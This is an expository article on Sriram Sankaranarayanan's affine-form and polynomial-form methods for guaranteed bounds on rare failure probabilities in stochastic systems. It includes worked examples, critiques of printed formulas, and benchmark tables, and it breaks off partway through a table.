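# Sriram Sankaranarayanan's work on polynomial forms and guaranteed bounds on rare failures

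## The problem of rare failures and the affine-form method of 2016

Sriram Sankaranarayanan is a professor of computer science at the University of Colorado Boulder and, according to his CU Boulder profile page, has chaired the department since July 1, 2026. He works on the automatic analysis of computer programs and the physical systems they control, such as robots and the artificial pancreas systems that treat type 1 diabetes.

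Part of this work concerns systems in which small random effects pile up over time. Wind pushes an aircraft off course by a slightly different amount at every moment, and someone has to judge whether it might hit a building further along. Sankaranarayanan, Chou and colleagues, in *Reasoning about Uncertainties in Discrete-Time Dynamical Systems using Polynomial Forms* (2020), open with an example of this kind. They model it as a discrete-time stochastic system, meaning a system whose next state is a fixed function of its present state and a fresh random disturbance:

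x(t+1) = f(x(t), w(t))

Here x(t) is the list of numbers that describes the state at step t, such as position and speed. The disturbance w(t) comes from a known distribution, and f is the update rule, which may be nonlinear. The starting state x(0) may also be random. An engineer may want to know the average of a state variable at a later step, or its other moments (averages of its powers). For safety, the more important quantity is usually a tail probability, which is the probability that a quantity passes a threshold far from its average. This is written P(x(t) ≥ c), where c is the failure threshold.

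In principle the answer is an integral over every random input up to step t. For a system that runs for 1,000 steps with two disturbances at each step, the integral has 2,000 dimensions. The region of integration is defined only indirectly, as the set of inputs that make the program end up past c. Nobody can compute such an integral exactly except in special cases.

### What clean simulation runs can show

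The obvious alternative is to run the model many times with random numbers and count the failures. This works well for common events. For rare ones the count is usually zero, which gives only a statistical upper bound on the failure probability. If the true probability is p, the chance of N runs without a failure is (1 − p)^N, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/N. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. If none of n patients has had the complication, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 3/n.

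If 100,000 runs produce no failure, they show only that the failure probability is below about 3 in 100,000. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes about 3 million runs without a failure. In the 2020 book chapter *Quantitative Analysis of Programs with Probabilities and Concentration of Measure Inequalities*, Sankaranarayanan gives one in a million as a typical target in verification and describes the number of simulations as often prohibitive in practice. The time needed depends on the model. For the robot arm described below, 100,000 runs took about 20 seconds, so 3 million would take about ten minutes, but the 3 billion needed for a limit of one in a billion would take a week. Importance sampling, which simulates from a distribution in which failures are common and then reweights the results, can reduce the number of runs, but it requires finding a suitable distribution first.

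A 95% limit comes from a procedure that may err in one experiment out of twenty, whereas a guaranteed bound is certain to hold if the model and its distributions are right. To get a guaranteed bound, the analyst has to reason about the update rule rather than a sample of its outputs.

### Intervals, and why they are too cautious

Interval arithmetic is the oldest tool for this. It replaces each uncertain number with a range that is certain to contain it and calculates with the ranges. The sum of [a, b] and [c, d] is [a + c, b + d]. Their product runs from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd. The final range contains every value that the calculation could produce.

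The ranges are safe but often far too wide, for two reasons. Intervals don't record where a number came from, so if x lies in [0, 1], interval arithmetic puts x − x in [−1, 1], although the answer is always 0. They also don't record probabilities, so the range has to cover the case where a thousand small errors all push in the same direction, even if they are much more likely to mostly cancel.

One way to put the probabilities back is to cut the range of each input into pieces, attach a probability to each piece and run the interval calculation on every combination. The result is a p-box, a pair of curves that enclose the true cumulative distribution of the output. The bounds are tight when there are few inputs, but ten pieces per input means 10ⁿ combinations for n inputs. In *Uncertainty Propagation using Probabilistic Affine Forms and Concentration of Measure Inequalities* (2016), Olivier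 Bouissou, Eric Goubault, Sylvie Putot, Aleksandar Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan put the practical limit at a few tens of random variables. They wanted bounds for programs with thousands of random inputs, so they had to avoid cutting up the inputs.

### Three inequalities

Instead of subdivision, they use concentration inequalities, a family of theorems from probability that limit how likely a random quantity is to be far from its average. Let X be the sum of n independent random variables X₁, …, Xₙ, let E(X) be its average, and let s be a positive distance above that average.

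Chebyshev's inequality uses only the variance, Var(X), which is the average squared distance from the mean:

P(X − E(X) ≥ s) ≤ Var(X) / s²

Chebyshev's inequality holds for any random variable with a finite variance, whether or not it is a sum, but the bound decays slowly. Doubling the distance from the mean only divides the bound by four.

The Chernoff-Hoeffding inequality requires that the terms be independent and that each Xᵢ stay within a known range from aᵢ to bᵢ:

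P(X − E(X) ≥ s) ≤ exp(−2s² / Σ(bᵢ − aᵢ)²)

Because s² is now in the exponent, the bound shrinks quickly as s grows. But it does not use the variance, so a variable that nearly always stays close to its mean affects the bound as much as one that jumps between the ends of the same range.

Bernstein's inequality uses both kinds of information. Write σᵢ² for the variance of Xᵢ, and let M be a number that no term's distance from its own mean can exceed. Then, again for independent terms,

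P(X − E(X) ≥ s) ≤ exp(−s² / (2Σσᵢ² + (2/3)Ms))

This bound is much tighter than the Chernoff-Hoeffding bound when the variances are small compared with the ranges, as they are for most models of measurement or steering error.

None of the three involves an integral over the inputs, and the computation they require does not grow rapidly with n. More inputs tend to help, since independent errors cancel. But the last two apply only to sums of independent terms, and the output of a nonlinear program does not have that form.

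### Turning a program into a sum

Affine forms close that gap. An affine form is a constant plus a weighted sum of noise symbols, used to represent a state variable:

a₀ + a₁y₁ + … + aₙyₙ

A noise symbol is a variable that represents one random input with a known distribution. For each symbol, the method of Bouissou and colleagues stores the range of values it can take (its support) and intervals guaranteed to contain its mean and some of its higher moments. The weights may also be narrow intervals.

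The analysis steps through the program one instruction at a time. A line that draws a random number introduces a new symbol. Adding two variables means adding their weights, with no loss: since the symbols keep their names, x − x comes out as exactly 0. Multiplication is harder. If A and B are the weighted sums in the two forms, then

(a₀ + A)(b₀ + B) = a₀b₀ + a₀B + b₀A + AB

and the last term contains products such as y₁y₂, which do not belong in an affine form. (The rule as printed in the paper counts a₀b₀ three times, evidently a slip of sign.) The method replaces each such product by a fresh noise symbol. The support of the fresh symbol is the interval product of the two old supports. If the two old symbols are independent, its moments are the products of theirs. If they are not, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality still confines the average of y₁y₂ to the range ±√(E(y₁²)E(y₂²)).

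The method handles sines, cosines and other smooth functions with a Taylor expansion, which approximates the function by a polynomial and adds an interval for the remainder. For sin(y₁), with y₁ between −0.2 and 0.2, the expansion gives y₁ − y₁³/6 plus a remainder of at most about 0.000014 in either direction. The method then replaces y₁³ with a new symbol y₂, with support from −0.008 to 0.008, and the remainder with another new symbol, y₃. The result is again an affine form, y₁ − [0.16, 0.17]y₂ + y₃.

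At this point the output is a sum, but its terms are no longer independent, because y₂ and y₃ both depend on y₁. The method keeps a dependence graph in which every fresh symbol points to the symbols it came from. Two symbols count as dependent if they share an ancestor. At the end of the program, the analysis groups linked symbols into clusters, so that symbols from different clusters are independent. Each cluster's part of the affine form becomes a single term Xᵢ, and the Chernoff-Hoeffding and Bernstein inequalities apply to the sum of these terms.

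All this assumes that the program never branches on a random value and that its loops run a fixed number of times. Many control and robotics models meet both conditions because they apply the same formula at each step, but a controller that switches modes when a noisy reading crosses a limit violates the first.

### The robot arm

The main example in the paper is a robot arm that repeats a cycle of ten moves 100 times. Each move has a nominal length of 1 and a nominal direction from a fixed list. The actual length is uniformly random between 0.98 and 1.02, and the actual angle differs from the nominal one by a random percentage with a standard deviation of 1%, cut off at 5%. The arm starts near the origin, with a random offset whose standard deviation is 0.05 and which cannot exceed 0.5. Each move adds d·cos(θ) to the horizontal position x, where d is the length and θ the angle. The question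 is how likely x is to reach 272 by the end.

Interval analysis alone places the final x between 210.5 and 324.3, a range too wide to determine whether failure is possible. The largest value in 100,000 simulations was around 271, so by the 3/N rule the probability of failure is below about 3 in 100,000, with 95% confidence.

The affine form for x took about 15 seconds to compute and has roughly 6,900 noise symbols. It places the mean of x between 265.9 and 268.9 and the variance between 0.17 and 0.2293. To be conservative, the calculation uses the upper end of each range, so the distance from the mean to the threshold is s = 272 − 268.9 = 3.1, and s² = 9.61.

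The 6,900 symbols fall into about 3,000 clusters, whose squared widths add up to 17.027. The Chernoff-Hoeffding inequality then gives a bound of exp(−9.61/8.5138), or about 0.32, which is much weaker than the estimate from the simulations. For Bernstein's inequality, Bouissou and colleagues take M = 0.1036. The denominator of the exponent is 2 × 0.2293 + (2/3) × 0.1036 × 3.1, or about 0.673, so the exponent is about −14.3 and the bound is 6.2 × 10⁻⁷. Reaching the same figure by simulation would take nearly 5 million runs without a failure, and the result would still hold with only 95% confidence.

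The value of M covers the errors of the individual moves but not the starting offset, which can lie as far as 0.5 from its mean. Read strictly, Bernstein's inequality requires M = 0.5 here, which raises the bound to about 0.0016. The smaller figure is still correct because the offset follows a normal distribution cut off symmetrically at ten standard deviations, and a variable of that shape satisfies the estimate inside Bernstein's proof whatever its range. The inequality as stated in the paper does not cover this case.

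| Inequality | Main quantities used | Bound on P(x ≥ 272) |
|---|---|---|
| Chernoff-Hoeffding | squared widths of the clusters, total 17.027 | 0.32 |
| Chebyshev | variance at most 0.2293 | 0.024 |
| Bernstein, M = 0.5 | variance and largest deviation, including the start | 0.0016 |
| Bernstein, M = 0.1036 | the same, with the shape of the start handled separately | 6.2 × 10⁻⁷ |

Even the figure in the last row is probably far above the true probability. Under a normal distribution with the same mean and variance, the probability of exceeding 272 would be less than one in ten billion. But such approximations are least reliable in the far tail, where a guarantee is most useful.

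A true normal distribution has unbounded support, so neither the Chernoff-Hoeffding nor the Bernstein inequality applies directly. The paper's remedy is to truncate each normal variable at five standard deviations and add the probability of landing outside that range, which is at most 6 × 10⁻⁷ per variable. The arm has 1,500 such variables by the paper's count, and its bound rises from 6.2 × 10⁻⁷ to about 9 × 10⁻⁴, nearly all of which is the added probability. Truncating farther out reduces the added probability but widens the ranges used in the inequality, and Sankaranarayanan suggests treating the choice of width as an optimization problem.

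The 2016 prototype's analysis of the arm did not account for rounding errors in computer arithmetic, which a complete guarantee would have to include. The result also depends as much on the affine form as on the inequality. When Sankaranarayanan and colleagues repeated the arm analysis in 2020, affine forms gave a bound of only 0.01.

### Where the bounds are weak

The paper tests eleven models. The largest, a model of anesthetic infusion, has 5,600 random inputs, and its analysis took a little over seven minutes. As a quick check on quality, the paper uses each inequality to bound the probability that the output passes the end of its own computed range, which is actually zero. For the arm, Bernstein's inequality gives a bound with more than 300 zeros after the decimal point. For two other models, the bounds are poor.

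One of them is a two-wheeled cart that drives through a list of 15 maneuvers three times. Each maneuver has a random error in speed and another in steering. Unlike the arm, which takes each direction from a list, the cart keeps its heading from one maneuver to the next, so an early steering error affects the rest of the path. The final position has about 4,500 noise symbols, and a single cluster accounts for almost the whole spread, since M is 197.8 and the end of the range is about 198 from the mean. Chernoff-Hoeffding bounds the probability of a value past the end of the range by 0.60, and Bernstein bounds it by 0.22.

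Those two numbers are close to the best that the inequalities can give in such a case. Suppose that only one cluster varies, by up to M on either side. At s = M, the Chernoff-Hoeffding bound is exp(−2M²/(2M)²), which is exp(−1/2), or 0.61. In Bernstein's inequality, the term (2/3)Ms alone keeps the exponent from going below −3/2, so the bound cannot drop under 0.22 however small the variance is. Both inequalities rely on independent deviations cancelling, which cannot happen with a single cluster, and the cruder Chebyshev inequality gives a smaller bound. The paper's table lists 0.016 for Chebyshev in the cart model, and the variance given in the appendix would support a figure about ten times smaller.

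The other is a model of tumor growth under attack by the immune system. The update at each step includes a square, a quotient and a product with fresh noise, all involving the current fraction of tumor cells, and after 100 steps all 200 noise symbols belong to one cluster. The best bound on the probability that the fraction reaches 0.6 is 0.405, again from Chebyshev's inequality. The computed mean is at most 0.57, so the threshold is not far out in the tail, but a bound of 0.405 is still of little use for making decisions.

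When a problem has only a few inputs, subdividing them can give tighter bounds than affine forms. The paper compares its method with an earlier p-box tool by Adjé and colleagues on the Ferson problem, a fifth-degree polynomial in two random variables. The p-box tool, which subdivides the inputs, confines the output to between 1.12 and 1.17 and shows that it falls below 1.13 with probability at most 0.05. Affine forms give a range from 1.05 to about 1.21 and a probability of at most 0.5, but they took about 0.01 seconds, compared with nearly 100 seconds for the p-boxes. The gap in precision may be larger than the paper's text suggests, since the constants in its appendix yield a bound of about 0.99 for affine forms at the same threshold.

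P-boxes also did better on a signal filter, giving a bound of 0.16 against 0.5 from affine forms. The threshold there is only about one and a half standard deviations from the mean. Concentration inequalities are weakest in that region, because the shape of the distribution matters and they use only ranges and moments. Affine forms did better on a third problem, in which a tank is filled through a noisy tap. They bounded the probability that the tank is not full after 20 steps by 0.5, against 0.63 from p-boxes. The p-box tool had also reported that the tank is always full within 26 steps. Bouissou and colleagues point out that this is wrong, because the probability of failure is tiny but not zero, and they bound it by one in a million.

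In the nonlinear examples, the analysis loses much of its precision when it replaces a product such as y₁y₂ with a fresh symbol. It keeps the product's range, some of its moments, and the fact that it depends on y₁ and y₂, but not the formula for that dependence. The polynomial forms of 2020 keep the product itself.

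## Polynomial forms, 2020: a polynomial plus an error interval

A polynomial form represents a state variable by a polynomial p in the noise symbols plus an error interval I, which is certain to contain everything the polynomial leaves out. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues define the form p + I as a set of functions. If w stands for the whole list of noise symbols, the set contains every function

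p(w) + g(w), where g(w) lies in I for every w

Here g can be any function that is measurable, a technical condition that ensures its probabilities exist. For example, the form (w₁ + w₂²) + [−0.1, 0.1] includes w₁ + w₂², w₁ + w₂² − 0.1 sin(w₁ + w₂), and functions that switch from one formula to another when a symbol changes sign. A form safely describes a state variable if the set contains the true function from the random inputs to that variable.

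Polynomial forms do not need the 2016 dependence graph, because they keep products in terms of the original symbols, which are all independent. Anything the polynomial leaves out goes into the error interval, and the method assumes nothing about how that part depends on the noise.

The paper also describes a form through probabilities. Under this description, a distribution belongs to p + I if the probability it gives to any range [a, b) equals the probability that p(w) + x falls in that range, for some constant x in I. This family is narrower than the set of functions. For example, when p = 0, I = [−1, 1] and w is uniform on [−1, 1], the function g(w) = w falls in [0, 0.5) with probability 1/4. A constant falls there with probability 0 or 1, so this description excludes g. The proofs in the appendix use the set of functions, so the guarantees do not depend on the narrower description.

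### Calculating with forms

To add two forms, the method adds the polynomials and adds the intervals. This is safe because if one error lies in I₁ and the other in I₂, their sum lies in I₁ + I₂. Multiplying by a constant scales both parts. As in ordinary interval arithmetic, the intervals don't cancel under subtraction. Subtracting w + [−0.1, 0.1] from itself cancels w exactly but leaves [−0.2, 0.2].

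For multiplication, take any function p₁ + g₁ from one form and any function p₂ + g₂ from the other. Their product is

p₁p₂ + p₁g₂ + p₂g₁ + g₁g₂

The new polynomial is p₁p₂, and the new interval has to cover the other three terms. It is

range(p₁)·I₂ + range(p₂)·I₁ + I₁·I₂

where range(p) is an interval that contains every value of p, found by interval arithmetic on the supports of the noise symbols. Suppose that w₁ and w₂ both lie in [−1, 1]. Then

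(w₁ + [−0.1, 0.1])(w₂ + [−0.1, 0.1]) = w₁w₂ + [−0.21, 0.21]

The interval is the sum of [−0.1, 0.1], [−0.1, 0.1] and [−0.01, 0.01]. No narrower interval would be safe here. With w₁ = −1, w₂ = 1 and errors of −0.1 and 0.1, the true product is −1.21, which is 0.21 below w₁w₂.

Repeated multiplication raises the degree, so the method truncates the polynomial by removing the terms above a chosen degree and adding their range to the error interval. The truncated form still contains every function that the original did, because the removed terms only take values in that range. Truncating the earlier product to degree one would remove w₁w₂ and leave 0 + [−1.21, 1.21], the same result as plain interval arithmetic. Polynomial forms therefore improve on intervals only through the terms that the polynomial keeps.

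To apply a smooth function h, such as a sine or an exponential, the method expands it as a Taylor series around c, the midpoint of the range of p:

h(z) = h(c) + h′(c)(z − c) + … + h⁽ʲ⁾(c)(z − c)ʲ/j! + R

It substitutes the form for z and works out the powers with the multiplication rule. By Taylor's theorem, the remainder R equals h⁽ʲ⁺¹⁾(ξ)(z − c)ʲ⁺¹/(j + 1)! for some unknown point ξ between c and z. Evaluating that expression with intervals covers every possible ξ, and the result goes into the error interval. (The paper prints xʲ⁺¹ where the remainder needs (x − c)ʲ⁺¹.)

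The 2020 program does all this with MPFI, an interval library that rounds outward, so its bounds also cover the rounding errors that the 2016 prototype did not account for.

### One step of a turning vehicle

The paper's running example is a vehicle with position (x, y), speed v and heading ψ. Its equations for a step of 0.1 seconds are

x′ = x + 0.1v cos(ψ)
y′ = y + 0.1v sin(ψ)
v′ = v + 0.1(−0.5(v − 10) + a)
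ψ′ = ψ + b

where a prime marks the value at the next step. A controller pulls the speed toward 10 meters per second. The disturbance a is uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, and b is normal with a standard deviation of 0.1, cut off at ±1.

Each starting value gets its own noise symbol. The position x(0) is w₀, uniform on [−0.1, 0.1], and y(0) is w₁. The speed v(0) is w₂, uniform on [6.5, 8], and the heading ψ(0) is w₃, with the same distribution as b. After one step the exact position is w₀ + 0.1w₂cos(w₃), and the paper gives the form

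x(1) = w₀ + 0.0999306w₂ − 0.05w₂w₃² + [−0.00055, 0.034]

The term w₀ is the starting position. The other numbers come from expanding the cosine around 0, which gives 1 − w₃²/2 + w₃⁴/24 plus a remainder between −1/720 and 0. Multiplying the second-order term by 0.1w₂ gives −0.05w₂w₃². The coefficient 0.0999306 is 0.1 × (1 − 1/1440), so the program moved the midpoint of the remainder into the polynomial. The rest of the remainder, ±1/1440, adds ±0.00056 to the error interval at the top speed of 8.

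Nearly all the rest of the interval comes from the fourth-order term, w₂w₃⁴/240. Truncation evidently removed this term, which has degree five. Its largest possible value is 8/240, or 0.033, but that requires a heading of ±1 radian, ten standard deviations from the mean. Its average is about 0.000009. The interval has to cover the worst case, however improbable, because truncation discards the probabilities of the term's values along with the term.

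### Means and other moments

The mean of a polynomial is easy to calculate when the noise symbols are independent, because the mean of a product of powers is then the product of the means. For x(1), the mean of w₀ is 0, the mean of w₂ is 7.25 and the mean of w₃² is 0.01. The polynomial therefore has mean

0.0999306 × 7.25 − 0.05 × 7.25 × 0.01 ≈ 0.7209

The unknown g always lies in I, so its average does too, no matter how g depends on the noise. Adding the error interval to the polynomial's mean puts the mean of x(1) between about 0.720 and 0.755, and the exact value is 0.7214. Keeping the fourth-order term in the polynomial would have made the interval about 30 times narrower.

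The calculation needs the symbols to be mutually independent, as the paper assumes when it introduces them. Its passage on moments mentions only pairwise independence, which is too weak. For example, suppose two variables are the results of fair coin tosses, each scored as 1 or −1, and a third is their product. Any two of the three are independent, but the product of all three is always 1, whereas the calculation would give it a mean of 0.

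For higher moments, the method first computes (p + I)² or a higher power with the multiplication rule. This multiplies the error interval by the range of p, which can make the resulting bounds too loose to be useful. For x(1), the rule puts the mean of the square between about 0.524 and 0.587. Subtracting the square of the mean, which lies between 0.519 and 0.570, shows only that the variance is at most 0.068. The true variance is 0.0052, and the polynomial part alone has the same variance to that precision. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues therefore use the moments of the polynomial for tail probabilities and account for the error interval separately.

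### What the method assumes

Every random input must have bounded support, since otherwise range(p) could be infinite, and its moments must be known. The update rule must be smooth, with derivatives of every order, so the method, like the 2016 one, cannot handle a program that branches on a random value. It also cannot handle an actuator that saturates at full power, because the formula has a corner there.

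For normal noise, the paper suggests the 2016 remedy of cutting off the tails and adding their probability to the failure bound. In Sankaranarayanan's 2020 analysis of the anesthetic model, a cutoff at five standard deviations adds about 0.003 to the bound. Moving the cutoff to about 7.4 standard deviations makes the added probability negligible, and the total bound from Bernstein's inequality falls to 3.25 × 10⁻⁸. That model is linear, but in a polynomial form, moving the cutoff out also widens the range of every truncated term. Doubling the cutoff multiplies the range of a fourth power by 16.

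The remedy works for probabilities, but it does not by itself bound a mean. An event with a probability of one in a billion can add at most that much to the probability of failure, but it can shift a mean by any amount if the values are large enough.

### Taylor models and polynomial chaos

The arithmetic is close to that of Taylor models, which mathematicians use to enclose the solutions of differential equations. Makino and Berz, in *Recent Advances in the Validated Integration of ODEs*, define a Taylor model as a polynomial and an interval whose sum contains a function everywhere on a given domain. Their rules for sums and products match those above, with truncation built into the product. But their variables have a domain and no distribution, so a Taylor model can bound where a system might go without giving the probability that it goes there. To control a growing error interval, they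 use shrink wrapping, which enlarges the polynomial slightly until its range covers the interval as well. This method does not carry over directly to polynomial forms because, although it preserves the set of reachable points, it can change which random input leads to which point, and so the probabilities.

Polynomial chaos starts from the probabilities. It writes a random quantity as a weighted sum of orthogonal polynomials, meaning the product of any two different ones averages to zero. The weights are averages, and the mean and variance can be computed directly from them. Kofnov, Moosbrugger and colleagues (2022), in *Moment-based Invariants for Probabilistic Loops with Non-polynomial Assignments*, point out that this works for unbounded noise, where a Taylor expansion fails. The average squared error tends to zero as the degree rises, but at any fixed degree the answer is an estimate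 without an error interval. Kofnov and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the average squared error for bounded noise, but this bound does not shrink as the degree rises.

Expanding a function of k variables to degree d in each takes (d + 1)ᵏ integrals, so polynomial chaos suits problems with few random inputs. Kofnov and colleagues avoid this by expanding only the individual sines, cosines and logarithms in a program. A tool called Polar then derives each moment as a formula in the number of steps, so a longer run takes no more time. The follow-up *Exact and Approximate Moment Derivation for Probabilistic Loops With Non-Polynomial Assignments* (Kofnov, Moosbrugger and colleagues, 2023) also gives exact moments for many programs with sines and cosines. For the turning vehicle at step 20, the exact mean of x is 15.608. Polynomial chaos gives 15.606 at degree nine but 14.443 at degree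 three, an error of more than a meter that can't be detected from the degree-three answer alone.

For the robot arm, Kofnov and colleagues use the exact method to find a mean of 268.852, which is outside the interval [268.87, 268.88] that Sankaranarayanan and colleagues guarantee. Kofnov and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to a lack of accuracy in polynomial forms. But low accuracy should only widen the interval, which must still contain the mean if the rules above are applied correctly. The likelier cause is an error in the program or a difference between the model it analyzed and the one in the paper.

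### Growth

At the vehicle's second step, the speed is 0.95w₂ + 0.5 + 0.1w₄ and the heading is w₃ + w₅, where w₄ and w₅ are the new disturbances. The second-order part of the cosine now contributes

−0.05(0.95w₂ + 0.5 + 0.1w₄)(w₃ + w₅)²

which multiplies out to nine terms. In x(1) it was a single term. For x(20), Sankaranarayanan and colleagues report a polynomial with 42 noise symbols and 269 terms, and a constant known to within [7.13, 7.60].

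That polynomial does not fit the equations above. The starting heading w₃ should affect all 20 steps, which would make the coefficient of w₂w₃² about −0.64, but the printed value is −0.05, the same as in x(1). The printed coefficients fit a vehicle whose heading is redrawn at each step instead of drifting. The polynomial for such a vehicle has exactly 269 terms up to degree four.

The problem is much harder when the heading drifts. Kofnov and colleagues ran the polynomial-form program on that version at degree two, and it took 1,057 seconds to place the mean of x(20) between −300,000 and 300,000. The heading has a standard deviation of only about 0.45 radians by then, but its support reaches ±20 radians, where the term ψ⁴/24 is over 6,000. Simply bounding the cosine between −1 and 1 would have placed x(20) within 18 meters of the origin. The error interval shows that a Taylor expansion is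 a poor choice when small disturbances add up inside a sine or cosine.

With n steps, |W| disturbances per step and a degree limit of d, the number of terms grows at most in proportion to (n|W|)ᵈ. Over 1,000 steps, a system with two disturbances per step could have about 2 million terms at degree two and 670 billion at degree four. Most models produce far fewer, because many combinations of symbols never occur, and the program can truncate terms whose range is small. Still, for a model of an underwater vehicle, Kofnov and colleagues measured running times of 2.9 seconds for 10 steps and 237 seconds for 20.

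One of the three reviewers objected mainly to this growth when Sankaranarayanan and colleagues submitted the paper to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The reviewer wrote that control and tracking systems usually have to estimate their uncertainty while running. Engineers therefore prefer methods such as the Kalman filter, which passes a compact summary from each step to the next and so does the same amount of work every time. A representation that keeps every past disturbance gets slower as the run goes on.

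According to the reviewer's note on their reply, the authors explained how fast the number of terms grows and argued that a threshold for dropping terms could limit the growth. They promised experiments on the threshold's effect. For use at run time, they suggested extending the method to a form of message passing, in which each step would pass a summary to the next. The reviewer agreed that this could work if one could turn a polynomial form back into a distribution, but doubted that it was as simple as the authors claimed. In the reviewer's view, approximating a distribution by a truncated series is almost always problematic unless one restricts the type of distribution. The published paper gives the growth rate and calls it prohibitive for thousands of steps, but it does not discuss use at run time.

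## Failure probabilities from polynomial forms: the 2020 bounds and benchmarks

To bound a failure probability, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues first remove the error interval from the question. Suppose that a state variable has the polynomial form p + I, where I runs from l to u, and that the system fails if the variable reaches c. Whatever the polynomial leaves out can add at most u, so the variable can reach c only if p reaches c − u. Therefore

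P(p + I ≥ c) ≤ P(p ≥ c − u)

The right-hand side involves only a polynomial in independent noise symbols, and the method can calculate its mean, E(p). It then substitutes the distance from the mean to the threshold, s = c − u − E(p), into the Chebyshev, Chernoff-Hoeffding or Bernstein inequality. If s is zero or negative, the inequalities give no useful bound. For a threshold below the mean, the method applies the same step to the negative of the variable. If failure depends on a function of several variables, the method first computes a polynomial form for that function.

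A wide error interval loosens the bound because it reduces s. After one step, the polynomial for the turning vehicle's position x(1) has mean 0.7209 and variance 0.0052, and the error interval reaches up to 0.034. For a threshold of 0.85, s is about 0.095 and Chebyshev's inequality gives a bound of 0.58, while the true probability is about 0.04. Without the error interval, s would be 0.129 and the bound would be 0.31.

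### Splitting the polynomial

Chebyshev's inequality needs only the variance of p, but the other two apply only to sums of independent terms, and the terms of a polynomial often share noise symbols. The method therefore links two symbols whenever they occur in the same term, then groups symbols that are connected by a chain of links. No term contains symbols from different groups, so the polynomial is a sum of independent parts, one for each group.

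The paper's example is

w₁w₂ + w₁² + w₃² + w₄w₅

Here w₁w₂ links w₁ to w₂, and w₄w₅ links w₄ to w₅. No term links w₃ to another symbol, so the independent parts are w₁w₂ + w₁², w₃² and w₄w₅.

Splitting also reduces the computation needed for Chebyshev's inequality, because the variance of a sum of independent parts is the sum of their variances. Squaring a polynomial with 269 terms produces 36,315 distinct pairs of terms, and splitting removes every pair whose terms come from different parts.

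The saving is larger for the fourth-moment version of Chebyshev's inequality, which shrinks faster as s grows:

P(p − E(p) ≥ s) ≤ E((p − E(p))⁴) / s⁴

Suppose that p − E(p) is the sum of two independent parts, X and Y, each with mean zero. In the expansion of (X + Y)⁴, the terms 4X³Y and 4XY³ average to zero, which leaves

E((X + Y)⁴) = E(X⁴) + E(Y⁴) + 6 Var(X) Var(Y)

The published conference paper prints a coefficient of 2 where the 6 should be. For example, the sum of two fair coins, each scored as 1 or −1, is 2 or −2 half the time and 0 otherwise, so its fourth moment is 16 × 1/2 = 8. The correct formula gives 1 + 1 + 6 = 8, but the printed one gives 1 + 1 + 2 = 4.

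This error is unsafe because a fourth moment that is too small gives a bound that is too small. For a sum of many small parts, the products of variances make up nearly all of the fourth moment, so the printed formula would give about a third of the true value. The paper does not specify which coefficient the software used, or which inequality produced each bound in its main results table.

A NeurIPS reviewer asked Sankaranarayanan and colleagues whether cumulants would take less computation. Cumulants are combinations of moments that add up across independent variables, so computing them requires no products between parts. The fourth cumulant is the fourth moment about the mean minus three times the squared variance. For each coin it is 1 − 3 = −2, so for the sum it is −4. Adding back three times the sum's squared variance, 3 × 2² = 12, gives a fourth moment of 8 again.

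### The turning vehicle

The paper's worked example bounds the probability that the turning vehicle's sideways position y is at least 2 meters after eight steps. The program truncates terms of degree seven or more at every step and ends with a polynomial of degree six in 20 noise symbols. Chebyshev's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.009. Bernstein's inequality gives 0.81 and Chernoff-Hoeffding gives 0.95, both of which are nearly useless.

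The speed multiplies the sine of the heading at every step, so the symbol for the starting speed shares terms with all the heading symbols and links them into one large part. As with the two-wheeled cart in 2016, this leaves almost no independent deviations to cancel each other, and Chebyshev's inequality gives a better bound than the other two inequalities.

The Chernoff-Hoeffding bound can become tighter than the Chebyshev bound further out in the tail, because exp(−γs²) eventually falls below β/s² for any positive β and γ. With the 2016 constants for the robot arm, the two bounds cross about 6.7 from the mean, well inside the arm's computed range. With the constants implied by the vehicle's bounds, they cross more than 30 meters from the mean. The vehicle travels less than 8 meters in eight steps, so Chebyshev's inequality gives the tighter bound at every relevant threshold.

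The bound of 0.009 does not fit the equations printed in the paper, in which the heading drifts. There, y(8) has a variance of about 1.2, so Chebyshev's inequality would give a bound of about 0.2. The true probability is slightly above 0.01, which exceeds the published bound. If the vehicle takes a new random heading at each step, the variance is about 0.05 and Chebyshev's inequality gives 0.009. The paper's 20-step polynomial also fits this version, so the program probably analyzed it in both cases.

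### Cutting weak links

Sometimes only a few small terms connect a large part. Moving them into the error interval splits the part but shortens the distance s. To choose the terms, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues use balanced partitioning. They draw a graph with one node for each noise symbol and weight each link by the total width of the ranges of the terms that contain both symbols. They then look for a division into K groups, each with a minimum size, that cuts the least total weight. This problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case quickly, so they use a general-purpose optimization program.

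They tried the idea on the cart-pole, a cart that moves back and forth to balance a pole. The query is whether the cart's position x reaches 2 after eight steps.

| Groups (K) | Chernoff-Hoeffding | Bernstein | Chebyshev | Query time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no partitioning | 0.1664 | 0.066 | 0.0065 | 1.4 s |
| 3 | 0.1276 | 0.055 | 0.0065 | 1.2 s |
| 7 | 0.0918 | 0.044 | 0.0065 | 38.9 s |
| 8 | 0.0756 | 0.039 | 0.0065 | 2,277 s |

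Increasing the number of groups from three to eight raises the query's running time from about a second to 38 minutes. The two exponential bounds improve but remain well above Chebyshev's, which does not change because the variance hardly depends on how the polynomial splits. The number of independent parts rises from 11 to 16, but the largest part shrinks only from 92 terms to 78. In a query about the pole's angle, Chebyshev's bound also stays the same, at 0.0198, while the best Bernstein bound is 0.135. The paper calls this study preliminary, and on this evidence the partitioning is not worth the extra computing time.

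### Eight benchmarks

The main test covers eight nonlinear models from robotics, physics and biology. For each, the C++ program computed polynomial forms and used them to bound the means of some state variables and the probabilities of one or two events. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues ran the 2016 affine-form method on the same models. They also wrote a Python version of each model and simulated it, 100,000 times according to the paper.

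The table shows five of the models. The rimless wheel is a simple model of walking, in which a wheel with spokes but no rim rolls down a slope. Its state x is the squared speed of rotation, and the wheel stops if x falls to zero. In the Ebola model, e is the fraction of the population in the exposed stage of the disease. The Van der Pol model consists of three coupled oscillators, and y₃ belongs to the third.

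| Model | Result | Polynomial forms | Affine forms | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rimless wheel, 2,000 steps | mean of x | 1.791 to 1.792 | 1.02 to 3.73 | 1.7911 |
| | P(x ≤ 0) | 0.036 | 0.61 | 0 |
| | time | 46.1 s | 75 s | 341.3 s |
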